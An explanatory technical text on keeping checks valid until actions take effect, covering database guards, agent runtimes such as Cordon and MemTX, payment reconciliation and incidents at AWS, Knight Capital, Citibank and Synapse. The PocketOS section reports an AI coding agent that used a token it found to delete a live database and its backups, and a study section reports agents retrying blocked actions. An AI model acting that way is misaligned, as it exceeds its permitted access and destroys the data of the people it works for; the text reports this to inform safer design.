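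Any harm from delay counts as part of B, the gain from acting. Suppose the disk with the customer records is nearly full, and leaving the originals there will stop the shop's database, at a cost of $10,000. For a single record whose loss would cost $100, the limit for deletion rises from 0.01% to 99%. If deleting that record were the only way to prevent the failure, the system should delete it even without proof of a copy.

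Acting before the missing event arrives is rarely the only option. Deleting the 997 originals with confirmed copies frees almost all of the space, and the program can move the other three to another disk. A shop that is unsure about a refund can tell the customer that it is looking into the payment, which takes little effort and doesn't risk refunding the customer twice. A hospital may not be able to split the decision this way. A nurse may have given a dose and not yet charted it, so a missing entry is weak evidence that the patient still needs the drug. But waiting for the entry may leave the patient untreated, so someone has to ask the nurse.

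A person may also fail to answer before the deadline, so every open case needs a default action. For the three customer records, the default is to keep the originals. For the refund, the software can safely send the request again if a valid key exists. Otherwise, it should leave the refund open and tell the customer.

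## How does a check stay valid until the action takes effect?

At 14:30, the checking program confirms that the archive holds an exact copy of customer record 412. At 14:34, an employee enters the customer's new address in the original. At 14:36, the program deletes the original, and the new address is lost. The agent's report, the log and the program's verdict were all correct at 14:30, but the verdict was out of date by the time the program deleted the record.

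The time between a check and the moment the action takes effect is the check-to-action gap. Suppose there are n records, each changes r times per minute on average, and the gap lasts g minutes. If changes come independently and at a steady rate, the chance that at least one record changes during the gap is

1 − e^(−n × r × g).

If 997 records each change about once a month, the chance that at least one changes between the check and the action is about 21% for a ten-minute gap and about 0.04% for a one-second gap. A shorter gap lowers the risk of acting on an outdated check but can't eliminate it, and nobody can guarantee a short gap, because a program may stall in between. To eliminate the risk, the system that carries out the action has to test the condition, called a guard, as it acts and refuse if the condition isn't met.

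### Version checks and conditional writes

The simplest guard uses a version number, which the database raises by one whenever someone changes the record. The program records that record 412 is at version 17 when it checks the copy. Before deleting, it reads the version number again and stops if it is now 18. But the employee may still save the new address between this second check and the deletion.

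A conditional write combines the two steps by putting the test into the command that makes the change. In SQL, the standard language for database commands, a conditional delete could look like this:

```sql
DELETE FROM customers
WHERE id = 412
  AND fingerprint = 'a91c'
  AND legal_hold = FALSE
RETURNING id;
```

- `DELETE FROM customers` names the action and the table. On its own, this line would delete every customer.
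- `WHERE id = 412` limits the deletion to one record.
- `AND fingerprint = 'a91c'` requires the record's present content to match the archived copy, whose fingerprint is a91c. After the change of address, the original has a different fingerprint, so the database deletes nothing.
- `AND legal_hold = FALSE` blocks the deletion if someone has meanwhile ordered the company to keep the record for a court case.
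- `RETURNING id` asks the database which record it deleted. The answer "412" confirms the deletion. An empty answer means that a condition failed or that the record was already gone, so the program has to look up which.

If another program is changing the row, a deletion in the PostgreSQL database waits, then tests its conditions on the new values. This works only if the database itself recomputes the fingerprint with every change. If another program updates the fingerprint a minute later, a deletion during that minute could pass the check using an outdated fingerprint.

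A version guard would replace the two middle conditions with `AND version = 17`. It is easier to write because nobody has to list the relevant conditions, but it also blocks the deletion after a harmless change, such as a new "last viewed" date. Many services outside databases also accept such conditions. Web services, for example, can support them through the standard If-Match request header.

### Locks and fencing tokens

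A lock prevents changes between the check and the action instead of detecting them. The program locks record 412, checks the copy, deletes the original and releases the lock, and anyone who wants to edit the record has to wait. That is fine for a few milliseconds, but it is a poor solution if an agent spends five minutes planning or a manager has to approve the step, because nobody can edit the customer's record during that time.

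Locks also need a time limit, or a program that crashes would keep its lock forever. But with a limit, a program may take a lock for one minute, stall for two, and then carry on as if it still held the lock, even though a second program has since taken it.

A fencing token prevents a program that stalled while holding a lock from overwriting newer data. Each time the lock service grants the lock, it issues a higher number, say 33 to the first program and 34 to the second. Every write has to include the number, and the storage system remembers the highest one it has received. Once a write with number 34 has arrived, the storage system rejects any write with number 33. The storage system still accepts the stalled program's write if it arrives first.

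### An outdated check at AWS

In October 2025, an old write replaced a newer one and made DynamoDB, one of Amazon's central database services, unreachable, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. One AWS program regularly drew up plans that listed the current addresses. Three others, called Enactors, worked independently to put the newest plan into the directory.

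1. An Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied. It made this check only once, at the start, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the planning program produced many newer plans. A second Enactor applied one of them quickly and started a clean-up to delete plans that were much older.
3. The first Enactor, still relying on its early check, wrote its old plan over the new one at DynamoDB's main address for the region.
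4. The clean-up then deleted the old plan because of its age, although it was now the active one. This removed every network address listed for the service.

The deletion also left the system in a state that the Enactors could not repair, so engineers had to fix it. The failure began at 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October. AWS had restored the directory by 2:25 AM, but that could not undo the hours of disruption to customers. Other services that depended on DynamoDB had trouble until the afternoon of 20 October.

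Each update ran in a transaction, so no address received only part of a plan. But the check of the plan's age ran outside the transaction, so the old plan still replaced the new one. Storing the latest plan's number in the directory and rejecting lower numbers would have prevented this. The clean-up also checked only whether a plan was old, not whether it was in use.

### Which changes should block an action?

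A guard can block too little and allow damage, or block too much, which stops useful work and tempts people to switch it off. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using a test system called ShiftGuard. The first version of the study, from September 2026, used a simulation, and a revision added tests on PostgreSQL.

ShiftGuard covers 16 operations in running computer systems, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting someone access. For each operation, it pairs changes that make the operation unsafe with similar changes that don't. In one case, an agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and proposes to promote it. Before the promotion takes effect, either the snapshot fails a new validation or someone updates an audit field. Both changes raise the snapshot's version from 17 to 18, but only the failed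 validation is a reason to stop. In a third variant, someone writes a monitoring note elsewhere and the version stays at 17.

In the main database test, a script proposed the correct action, and a second program made its change at the worst moment, after any separate check and before the write. Each method went through 3,520 trials, 1,600 with a harmful change, 1,600 with a harmless change and 320 with no change.

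| Method | Harmful change: unsafe writes | Harmless change to the record: blocked | Harmless change elsewhere: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Separate check before the write | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Guard on any change in the system | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Guard on the record's version | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Guard on the safety conditions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Permission checked in another system, other conditions in the write | 20% | 0% | 0% |

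Across all trials, 45.5% of writes were unsafe with no check, and the same share were unsafe with a separate check beforehand. That share is the 1,600 harmful changes divided by the 3,520 trials. The version guard blocked 80% of the harmless cases because 80% of them touched the record. A different mix of changes would alter both percentages, so the pattern in the table is more informative than the totals.

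A separate check did much better in another test, where the timing was random. Up to 16 programs changed records while agents paused for a fraction of a second before acting. In one setting, 66.0% of unchecked writes were unsafe. With a separate check just before the write, at most 0.2% were unsafe in any setting. A company that relies on such a check may go a long time without an accident. The AWS Enactor had also checked its plan, but an accident happened when a delay lengthened the gap between the check and the action.

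How often the version guard blocks actions needlessly depends on how often the records change. When 16 programs were making changes, 70% of which were harmless, it needlessly blocked 45.5% of all attempts. Agents safely completed 33.5% of attempts with the version guard, compared with 77.8% with the guard that checks the safety conditions. Speed hardly matters when choosing between guards, since all of them typically took well under a millisecond.

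Locking the row also prevented every unsafe write in the main test and never blocked a harmless case. It led to more safe completions than the guard on the conditions (89.8% compared with 74.4%) because the harmful change had to wait until the agent's write finished. That wait can be a problem for some changes. If a manager withdraws an approval, for example, the lock may let the action through just before the withdrawal takes effect.

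### Who supplies the version number?

A version guard needs the number of the version the agent saw. Either the model can write this number into its request, or the runtime can save it when it fetches the record. Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods on 3,456 proposals from three small open models. When the model supplied the number, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write, compared with none when the runtime supplied it.

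The errors came from models that miscopied the number. Phi-4-mini wrote a different version number from the one it had been shown in 43.7% of its proposals. If it saw version 17 but wrote 18, and a harmful change then raised the record to version 18, the numbers matched and the write went through. This led to unsafe writes in 14.7% of its decisions, compared with at most 1.1% for the two models that copied more accurately. Larger models may miscopy less, but there is no good reason to take the risk, because ordinary software can store the number and attach it, as it can with idempotency keys.

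The models' confidence ratings did not help identify unsafe proposals either. The models put 87% of their proposals in the highest of ten confidence bands, and the ratings separated safe from unsafe proposals about as well as chance. This is expected, since a model cannot observe changes made after it reads the data.

### Conditions that nobody listed

The guard on the safety conditions had a perfect score in the main test partly because the researchers wrote it and the scoring rules for the same set of tasks. They also tried five dangers that the listed conditions did not cover:

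- a new user of a file that the agent is about to delete
- an approval that expires before the agent grants access
- a newer snapshot that someone has already promoted
- a second replacement of the same password or key, already under way
- a limit on computing capacity that others have used up

All five got past the guard in all 20 trials. The version guard stopped the three that changed the record itself but missed the first and the last, which changed other tables. So a version guard offers some protection against dangers its designers didn't think of, but it also raises more false alarms. For a rare, irreversible action such as deleting a customer, using both guards may be worth the extra false alarms.

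Leaving out a listed condition was just as harmful. When the guard didn't check that company policy still allowed the action, it missed every withdrawal of permission. It also missed every withdrawal when it read the policy from an outdated saved copy.

Adding the missing condition is harder when it concerns another table. Zheng and colleagues made the file deletion conditional on nothing referring to the file. This worked if the new reference was already in the database when the deletion started. If the deletion overlapped with the adding of the reference, it read the table as it had been before the reference arrived, and in all 100 trials it deleted a file that something still needed. The solution was for both programs to take the same lock first, and for the deletion to check for references only after getting it. With this change, none of the 100 trials went wrong, and the typical deletion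 took 2.31 milliseconds instead of 2.10.

The conditional delete for record 412 has the same weakness, because its conditions cover the original and not the archive. If someone removes the archived copy after the check, the database will delete the only version left. The program should therefore place a hold on the archived copy, so that the archive's software refuses to remove it, then check the copy, and then run the conditional delete. If it checks before placing the hold, someone could remove the copy between those two steps.

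### What an agent does after a refusal

When a guard blocks an action, the wording of its message affects what the agent does next. Zheng and colleagues tested different messages on four small models, using 1,839 cases in which a harmful change had led to a block, so no retry could be safe.

| What the agent learned | Cases in which it tried the action again |
|---|---|
| The version had changed, with data from a copy that might be out of date | 48.2% |
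| The version had changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
| A required condition had failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
| Which condition had failed and its present value | 1.6% |

Retrying is a sensible response to "Version changed", which reads like a technical fault, but "Approval withdrawn" gives no reason to retry. Accurate data also helped, though more for some models than others. Llama-3.2-3B still retried in 86.7% of cases when it had the current data but only the version message. Naming the exact condition reduced retries by another 3.6 percentage points, less than the five points the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful difference.

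The guard would have blocked these retries too, so clear wording doesn't replace it. But an agent that keeps trying may look for another route, and a clear refusal makes that less likely. The study tested four small, compressed models that run on local machines, and no frontier models. Stronger models might retry less often, or they might be better at finding another route.

### Holding effects back until the checks pass

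A conditional write suits a single action whose conditions fit into one command. A longer task can do harm even though each step looks acceptable by itself. An agent may read a log that contains a password, summarise the log, and post the summary to a group chat. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a runtime that holds back the effects of the whole task until it has checked them together:

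1. The agent's changes to files go into a shadow copy. The agent can read them there, but nobody else can.
2. Messages and requests to outside services wait in an outbox.
3. Cordon records which earlier results each change or message is based on.
4. Before anything takes effect, it tests all the waiting effects against the user's instructions, the agent's permissions and the company's rules.
5. If they pass, it makes the file changes real and sends the messages. If they fail, it discards them.

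The test used 45 workflows, each with a built-in danger. An agent without protection caused the harmful effect in all 45. Protections modelled on existing products stopped 14 before the effect, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. In one of them, a clean-up command stayed inside a folder where the agent was allowed to work, so a sandbox, which restricts where a program can act, would have allowed it. In the shadow copy, the command deleted far more files than the rules permitted, so Cordon discarded the deletions.

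Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around the dangers Cordon is meant to catch, so a perfect score is less surprising than it looks. They don't report separately how often it blocks harmless actions. The nearest evidence is from ordinary tasks in two existing benchmarks. The agent completed 90.0% of the tasks in one with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and 100% in the other either way. Frequent wrong refusals would have lowered these scores, but rare ones might not have. When a person approved every flagged action, the average workflow time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds.

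For actions outside the company, staging shortens the time between the final check and the action but doesn't eliminate it. The request still has to reach the other service, and the facts may change before it arrives. A staged deletion should therefore include its own conditions when Cordon releases it.

### A gate between an agent's memory and its actions

Sometimes the agent's reason for acting changes. Agents that work together often share a memory, so one agent's note can lead another to issue a refund. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts a gate between this memory and every irreversible tool call. A new note starts as tentative and becomes committed once software has tested its source, its period of validity and whether it conflicts with other notes. If an agent has just noted that order 841 qualifies for a refund, the gate blocks the refund until the note is committed or the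 agent withdraws it. A stricter setting also requires at least one note in the memory to have passed the full procedure for actions with outside effects.

In 24 simulated refund cases, MemTX prevented every harmful refund with all five models tested. With the eight other methods, 12.5% to 50% of cases ended in harm, depending on the method and the model. A rebuilt version of Cordon was one of the eight and did badly, but Cordon was not designed to correct false notes.

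MemTX allowed 93.3 to 97.8% of legitimate actions in the main test, about the same as the other methods, so it did not achieve this by refusing more. Those results come from the weaker form of the gate. When Li and colleagues applied the strict setting to every transaction and started with notes that had not yet been through the full procedure, agents failed 13 to 17 more of the 56 hardest cases. The extra failures almost disappeared once the notes had been through the procedure, so a company that introduces such a gate can expect the most false alarms at the start.

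The gate also has gaps. The strict setting accepts any fully approved note, even one unrelated to the action. Retries can also defeat the test for outdated notes. MemTX rejects a note if someone has committed a newer one since the agent's transaction began. If the agent resubmits the old note in a new transaction, the newer note was committed before that transaction began, so the old one passes the test. With three of the five models, this happened so consistently that no method, including MemTX, kept the outdated notes out. The gate also checks only what the agents have written down. If a customer cancels a refund request by phone and nobody records it, the committed note is wrong and the gate allows the refund.

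### The PocketOS deletion

Cordon and MemTX both depend on the agent's calls going through them. In April 2026, an agent called a cloud provider directly and deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, PocketOS founder Jeremy Crane said that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the live database and its backups with a single call, which led to a 30-hour outage.

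Techzine reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by itself. On the user's machine, it found an access token for Railway, which hosted the database, and used the token to delete a storage volume. The agent later said it had acted on unverified assumptions.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token was valid and gave access to everything in the customer's account, so Railway's software carried out the request. Anyone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but the same request from a program deleted the volume immediately. Another customer had lost a volume in the same way on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the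 company's help forum, that the 48-hour window applied only to the website.

Early reports said that months of data were permanently lost. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* confirms that Railway later recovered the database, but neither the agent nor PocketOS could have known in advance that the deletion was recoverable with outside help.

A version check would not have helped here, because the agent had never established what it was deleting and no data had changed between a check and the action. Railway's software would have refused the call if it had tested whether the volume belonged to the staging environment, or if the agent's token had been limited to that environment. Railway already offered such tokens. Cordon might also have helped, since it blocks network access for an agent's commands unless someone has allowed it. But an agent that holds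 a powerful token and can reach the network can bypass any check on its own side, so the last check has to be in the system that carries out the action.

### Delayed deletion

Railway responded by delaying deletions made by programs too, so a volume that a program deletes now remains recoverable for 48 hours (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). Abdelwahab's simplified code calculates a deletion time and marks the volume as scheduled for deletion. Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well. People can cancel a deletion before it becomes final, which gives some protection against mistakes that the designers' listed conditions don't cover, as long as someone notices them within two days.

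The delay can produce a false report. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway customer, meirelon, complained that volumes stayed in the list after Railway's tools reported deleting them. The deletions had worked, and the volumes were waiting for the 48 hours to pass, so this was a false report of non-completion. meirelon repeated the deletions several times, which did no harm because scheduling a deletion twice changes nothing. A status in the list such as "scheduled for deletion on Thursday at 14:36" would have prevented the misunderstanding.

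A delay also lengthens the gap between the check and the action. If the software tests its conditions only when it schedules the deletion, the results may be two days out of date when the data is deleted. For example, someone may place a legal hold on record 412 on the second day. The final deletion therefore needs the same conditions as the SQL command above, even if the program has already tested them.

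## How do payment systems match what was reported with what moved?

Railway gives its customers 48 hours to cancel a deletion. Some payments have a similar delay, while others become irreversible within seconds. Banks and companies therefore check payments twice. Before a payment leaves, they check whether it should be made. Afterwards, they do what accountants call reconciliation, which means comparing two separately kept records of the same payments and explaining every difference. Reconciliation can find more because it includes what the bank did, but it usually comes too late to stop a wrong payment.

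### One payment and its status messages

Suppose a shop's AI agent pays a supplier's invoice for $1,200 by bank transfer and reports, "I have paid the supplier." The payment passes through five stages. Many banks exchange messages about these stages in a standard format called ISO 20022. The message names are in brackets below.

| Stage | What happens | Status message | What the message leaves open |
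|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The shop sends its bank a payment order (pain.001) | "Received" (pain.002) | whether the bank will carry out the order |
| Authorisation | The bank checks the sender's rights and the available funds | "Accepted" (pain.002) | whether any money has moved |
| Clearing | The shop's bank sends the details to the supplier's bank (pacs.008), and the banks establish who owes what | Acceptance or rejection between the banks (pacs.002) | whether the banks have paid each other |
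| Settlement | Money moves between the banks' own accounts, often at a central bank | Debit or credit notice (camt.054), later the account statement (camt.053) | whether the right payee got the right amount |
| Finality | The right to revoke the payment ends | often none | whether a court could still order the money's return |

Some systems clear and settle payments in a single step. Each bank sends notices only to its own customers, so the shop's debit notice proves that money left the shop's account, but not that it reached the supplier's.

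Several ISO 20022 status codes have names that begin with "accepted", and two of them are easy to confuse because they differ by one letter. ACSC means that settlement on the payer's account is complete, and ACCC means the same for the payee's account. A program that treats ACSC as proof that the payee has the money will wrongly report success whenever the payee's bank later returns the payment.

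Payment systems often don't send a separate message when a payment becomes final, so the payer has to work this out from the system's rules. A transfer over Fedwire, the US Federal Reserve's system for large payments, is final once the Federal Reserve credits the receiving bank. On the ACH network, which US companies use for wages and bills, the sender has five banking days to send a reversal of a duplicate or a wrong amount, though the payee may have spent the money by then. Cardholders can often dispute a payment for several months after making it.

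### Reconciliation step by step

To find out what really happened to its payments, the shop compares its ledger with the bank's statement.

1. **Get both records from their own sources.** The shop takes the ledger from its accounting software and downloads the statement directly from the bank. If the agent supplied the statement, the shop would be comparing the agent's report with itself.
2. **Compare control totals.** These are sums over a whole record, such as the number of lines and the total amount. The statement also has a built-in test of completeness: the opening balance plus all movements must equal the closing balance, and today's opening balance must equal yesterday's closing balance. Few event logs have anything as good.
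3. **Match the lines by a key.** The best key is a reference that appears in both records. Without one, the software has to use the amount, the date and the payee's name, which is less reliable.
4. **Apply tolerances.** The software may accept a payment that arrives two days late, or an amount that is a few cents off because of a currency conversion. A generous tolerance can hide a lot of money, since a $1 difference on each of 100,000 lines adds up to $100,000.
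5. **Match groups of lines.** A card processor might pay out sales of $40, $60 and $100 in one sum of $194.20, after a fee of $5.80. The software needs the processor's own list of sales for this. If it just looks for any group with the right total, 20 open ledger lines offer more than a million possible groups, and one of them may fit by chance.
6. **Explain what remains and track its age.** Each unmatched line gets a likely cause, a responsible person and a date by which someone must resolve it.

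Suppose the shop's ledger lists five payments for Monday, and the bank's statement also has five lines.

| Reference | Ledger | Bank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-101 | $400 | $400 | match |
| P-102 | $250 | $250 and $250 | paid twice |
| P-103 | $1,200 | $1,020 | wrong amount |
| P-104 | $90 | $90 | match |
| P-105 | $610 | no line | late |

The number of lines agrees, because the duplicate makes up for the late payment. The totals don't. The ledger adds up to $2,550 and the bank lines to $2,010, a difference of $540. The three problems explain all of it:

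$610 (late) + $180 (underpaid) − $250 (paid twice) = $540.

Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine. The $180 difference is a multiple of nine, so someone probably typed 1,020 instead of 1,200.

The agent's report of "paid" is confirmed for P-101 and P-104 and contradicted for P-103. P-102 was paid, but more than once. P-105 is undetermined. It may have missed the bank's Monday deadline and should then appear on Tuesday's statement. If it is still missing on Wednesday, the shop should ask the bank before paying again. P-103 needs a further payment of $180, but an agent that only learns "P-103 failed" might send another $1,200.

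The deadline for resolving a difference should be shorter than the time the shop has to recover the money. If P-102 went over the ACH network, the shop has five banking days to reverse it. If the shop reconciled monthly, most of the month's payments would be too old to reverse by the time it found a duplicate.

### What reconciliation cannot see

The comparison can miss errors that cancel each other out. If one supplier gets $50 too much and another $50 too little, the totals still agree. Matching line by line reveals this, but matching by group may not, because two wrong sales within one card payout can add up to the right sum. If two suppliers are each owed $250 and receive each other's payments, the records match even line by line when the bank lines contain only a reference and an amount.

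Reconciliation also misses an error that comes from a source both records share. If the agent misreads a $1,200 invoice as $12,000 and writes that amount into both the ledger and the payment order, the bank pays $12,000, the two records match, and the supplier receives $10,800 too much. To detect this, the shop needs a record that the agent did not create. Many companies use a three-way match, comparing the invoice with the original order and the warehouse's record of the delivery before they pay.

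### Time between release and detection

Let v be the value of wrong payments per minute, T the time in minutes until someone detects and stops them, H the time for which the system holds each payment before release, and r the share of the money that the payer gets back. The loss is then roughly

v × (T − H) × (1 − r), or zero if H is at least as long as T.

Suppose an agent starts sending duplicate refunds of $80 at 9:00, one each minute. A reconciliation at 18:00 finds 540 of them, worth $43,200. If half the customers return the money, the shop loses $21,600. If the software instead holds every refund for 30 minutes and a check runs every 20 minutes, the shop can stop the duplicates before any money leaves. Without the check, the hold would only delay the same refunds by half an hour.

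Banks process ordinary transfers in batches, and the cut-off time for each batch gives the payer a chance to check its payments before they go out. If the shop finishes its payment file at 14:00 and the cut-off is 17:00, it has three hours to compare the file with the ledger, search for repeated references and query unusual amounts. In the example above, this would have stopped the duplicate and the wrong amount if the shop's own software had caused them. If the bank had caused them, only the statement could have revealed them, so a company needs to check both the file and the statement. Instant payment systems settle within seconds at any hour, so the payer has to build the delay into its own software.

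Card payments allow a longer delay because a shop can place a hold on the money when the customer orders and collect it only after the carrier has scanned the parcel. This way, an agent's false report of "shipped" doesn't lead to a charge. The hold expires, often after about a week for online purchases, and the shop then needs a new authorisation.

Many US banks offer a service called positive pay, which reconciles paper checks before they are paid. A company sends the bank a list of the checks it has written, and the bank compares each check's number and amount with the list before paying it. The weakness is again that the list and the check can come from the same source, so an employee who can add a fraudulent check to the list can get it past the comparison.

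### Knight Capital: the fills that never reached the router

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes and eventually lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

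Knight's router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, had once counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

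In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. When the first orders with that switch reached the eighth server, Power Peg started up without its counter. It handled 212 customer orders and produced over 4 million trades, about 19,000 for each order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but the router never received this information.

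Knight's staff could have used several records to stop the trading. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. Trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to an open order went into a holding account, which worked much like a list of unexplained differences in a reconciliation. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account also held positions from other sources.

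Their main monitoring tool tracked only completed trades, gave no automatic warnings and fell behind when trading was heavy. While the engineers searched for the fault, the router kept sending orders. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, and this started Power Peg on them too.

The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a guard could have tested a simple condition before each new order:

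shares already traded + shares in open orders + shares in the new order ≤ shares in the customer's order.

The first term requires reports of completed trades, which the router lacked. But even a count of the shares it had sent out, minus cancellations, would have shown within moments that it was far over the limit. Knight lost about $10 million per minute of trading, so even reconciling every 15 minutes would have been slow. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks before orders reach the market.

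### Citibank: three approvals of the same mistake

In August 2020, Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and planned to send the lenders nearly $8 million in interest, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. It also sent them the full principal, which brought the total to about $900 million.

According to the trial court's judgment of February 2021, one employee of a contractor entered the payment, a second checked it, and a Citibank manager gave the final approval. To keep the principal inside the bank, they had to enter an internal account number in three fields of the loan software. They filled in only one, and all three believed that this was enough.

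Three reviewers who each independently miss 10% of errors will together miss only one in 1,000. But if they share a misunderstanding, the second and third reviews add almost nothing. At Citibank, all three misunderstood what the same entry would do. A control total would have let the bank compare the amount about to be sent with the amount it expected to send, without relying on anyone's understanding of the entry. The bank expected to send about $8 million, but was about to send more than a hundred times that amount.

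The mistake did not show in the lenders' records either, because the amounts exactly matched what Revlon owed them, although the debt wasn't due yet. The law firm Choate (2022) reports that some lenders agreed to return about $385 million, while others refused to return more than $500 million. The trial court let those who refused keep the money under a New York doctrine that protects creditors who are paid a genuine debt by mistake and don't know of the mistake.

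The Second Circuit overturned that judgment in September 2022, in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022). According to the law firm Vinson & Elkins, it did so because the lenders had enough warning signs that they should have asked about the payment, and because the loan was not yet due. Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. So a transfer can be final within the payment system and still be open to challenge in court, in this case for 28 months. It would be unwise to design a check that relies on such a challenge succeeding, since the trial court had ruled against Citibank.

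After the dispute, lenders and banks added clauses to loan agreements that oblige recipients to return mistaken payments. The trial court also suggested that banks announce each payment in advance, with its exact size and purpose. Faegre Drinker quotes the court's model notice, which states that anything above the stated sum is an error. The clauses make it easier to recover the money, and the notice gives the recipient something to compare the payment with. The notice has to come from a separate source, because if the same misread entry had produced both the notice and the payment, the notice would have announced the wrong sum.

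### Synapse: a ledger without enough money behind it

Synapse, a US company that connected financial apps with banks, filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. Its ledger recorded how much belonged to each app user, but most of the money was in pooled accounts at its partner banks. In June, the court-appointed trustee reported that users were still owed about $265 million, while the banks held about $180 million, or roughly 68% of that amount (McWilliams, 2024, *Amended Chapter 11 Trustee’s Initial Status Report*).

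Synapse could send a user's deposits to one bank and pay the same user's withdrawals from another, which made it hard for any single bank to notice a mismatch. If a user deposits $100 at Bank A and then withdraws $40 through Bank B, the ledger correctly shows $60, but Bank A holds $100 and Bank B has paid out $40 for someone who never deposited anything there. Neither bank can confirm the $60 from its own records. Confirming it requires comparing the ledger with the records of all the banks together, including every transfer between them.

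By the time the banks tried this, much of what they needed was gone. Synapse and its brokerage subsidiary had kept their records intertwined in one database. Synapse dismissed all its staff on 24 May, and one of the banks, Evolve, said it couldn't interpret the ledger without people who knew the system. The banks also didn't know whether Synapse had changed the allocation of money between them in its last days, or why some of them had been assigned accounts with negative balances. The bankrupt company couldn't afford an outside accounting firm.

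Another bank, AMG, asked the app companies to confirm the balances in Synapse's ledger, and nearly all of them did. Some had kept detailed records of their own, so they weren't just repeating Synapse's figures. But two records of what users are owed can agree even when the money is missing, so someone has to compare them with the cash to find a shortfall.

Two weeks later, McWilliams (2024), in *Chapter 11 Trustee’s Third Status Report*, put the shortfall at $65 million to $96 million. The range reflected uncertainty about whether roughly $31 million in interest and rebates at some banks belonged to users. The banks said they had fully reconciled a much smaller group of accounts outside the brokerage programme, where no shortfall had turned up.

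By December 2024, the banks had paid out $191 million of the $219 million in pooled funds, according to McWilliams's *Chapter 11 Trustee's Thirteenth Status Report* (2024). AMG and a third bank, Lineage, had matched all transfers between them, but the estimated shortfall had hardly changed. Evolve was telling some users that they would get considerably less than the ledger showed, and it had rejected appeals from users who sent in their own transaction histories. When the trustee later asked the court to convert the case to a liquidation or dismiss it, she still could not say exactly how much was missing or where it had gone, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal*.

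### The rule proposed after Synapse

In September 2024, the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, responded with a proposed rule, *Recordkeeping for Custodial Accounts* (2024). It would require banks to keep records of who owns how much of each pooled account. Banks could leave the record-keeping to a company like Synapse, but according to Fenwick's *FDIC Proposes More Oversight on Custodial Deposit Accounts*, they would need uninterrupted access to the records, daily reconciliation and an annual independent review. Each requirement addresses a failure in the Synapse case. The FDIC (2024) cited the banks' difficulties in obtaining and reconciling Synapse's records, along with more than a thousand consumer inquiries and complaints.

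A daily comparison would limit how long a shortfall can grow, though it would not stop a wrong transfer on the day it happens. American Banker reports that Travis Hill, then the FDIC's vice chair, told its board that frequent reconciliations would have exposed Synapse's problems much sooner. He also worried about the burden on banks and wanted a minimum size below which the rule would not apply.

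The proposed rule appears to have gone no further. *New Administration Outlook* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) reports that in March 2025 the FDIC withdrew several other proposals but neither withdrew this one nor announced a next step. *Agencies Propose Revisions To Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (Mondaq) explains that in September 2026 the FDIC and other agencies proposed to replace their separate, general guidance on how banks manage outside companies, because banks had interpreted it too broadly. *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's newsletter, has a long list of regulatory changes that includes the new guidance but no final rule on pooled accounts. The list is incomplete, so the omission is only weak evidence that the proposal has stalled.

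### What payment protocols for AI agents record

When an AI agent buys something, the merchant and the bank can't tell from an ordinary card payment whether the customer wanted the purchase. Several protocols from 2025 address this, mostly by recording who gave permission for what.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates. If the customer is present, a cart mandate records the exact items and price the customer approved. If the agent shops alone, an intent mandate records the customer's limits, such as a maximum price. A payment mandate shows the card network and the customer's bank that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present. The merchant can verify the signatures and compare the order with the mandate. Valid signatures don't rule out a mistaken purchase, such as a $180 pair of running shoes in the wrong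 size when the mandate permits running shoes for up to $200.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe released in the same month, gives the merchant a payment token that works only for that merchant, up to a maximum amount and for a limited time. The payment provider checks these limits when it makes the charge, so it doesn't rely on the agent's account of what the customer allowed. The provider would reject a $2,000 charge on a $200 token, but the token can't show whether the goods arrived.

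Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, lets merchants check an agent's identity. The agent signs its requests to the merchant's website, and the merchant can check that a registered agent sent them recently and meant them for that site. This helps the merchant distinguish a shopping agent from a malicious program, but it doesn't show whether the agent understood its customer.

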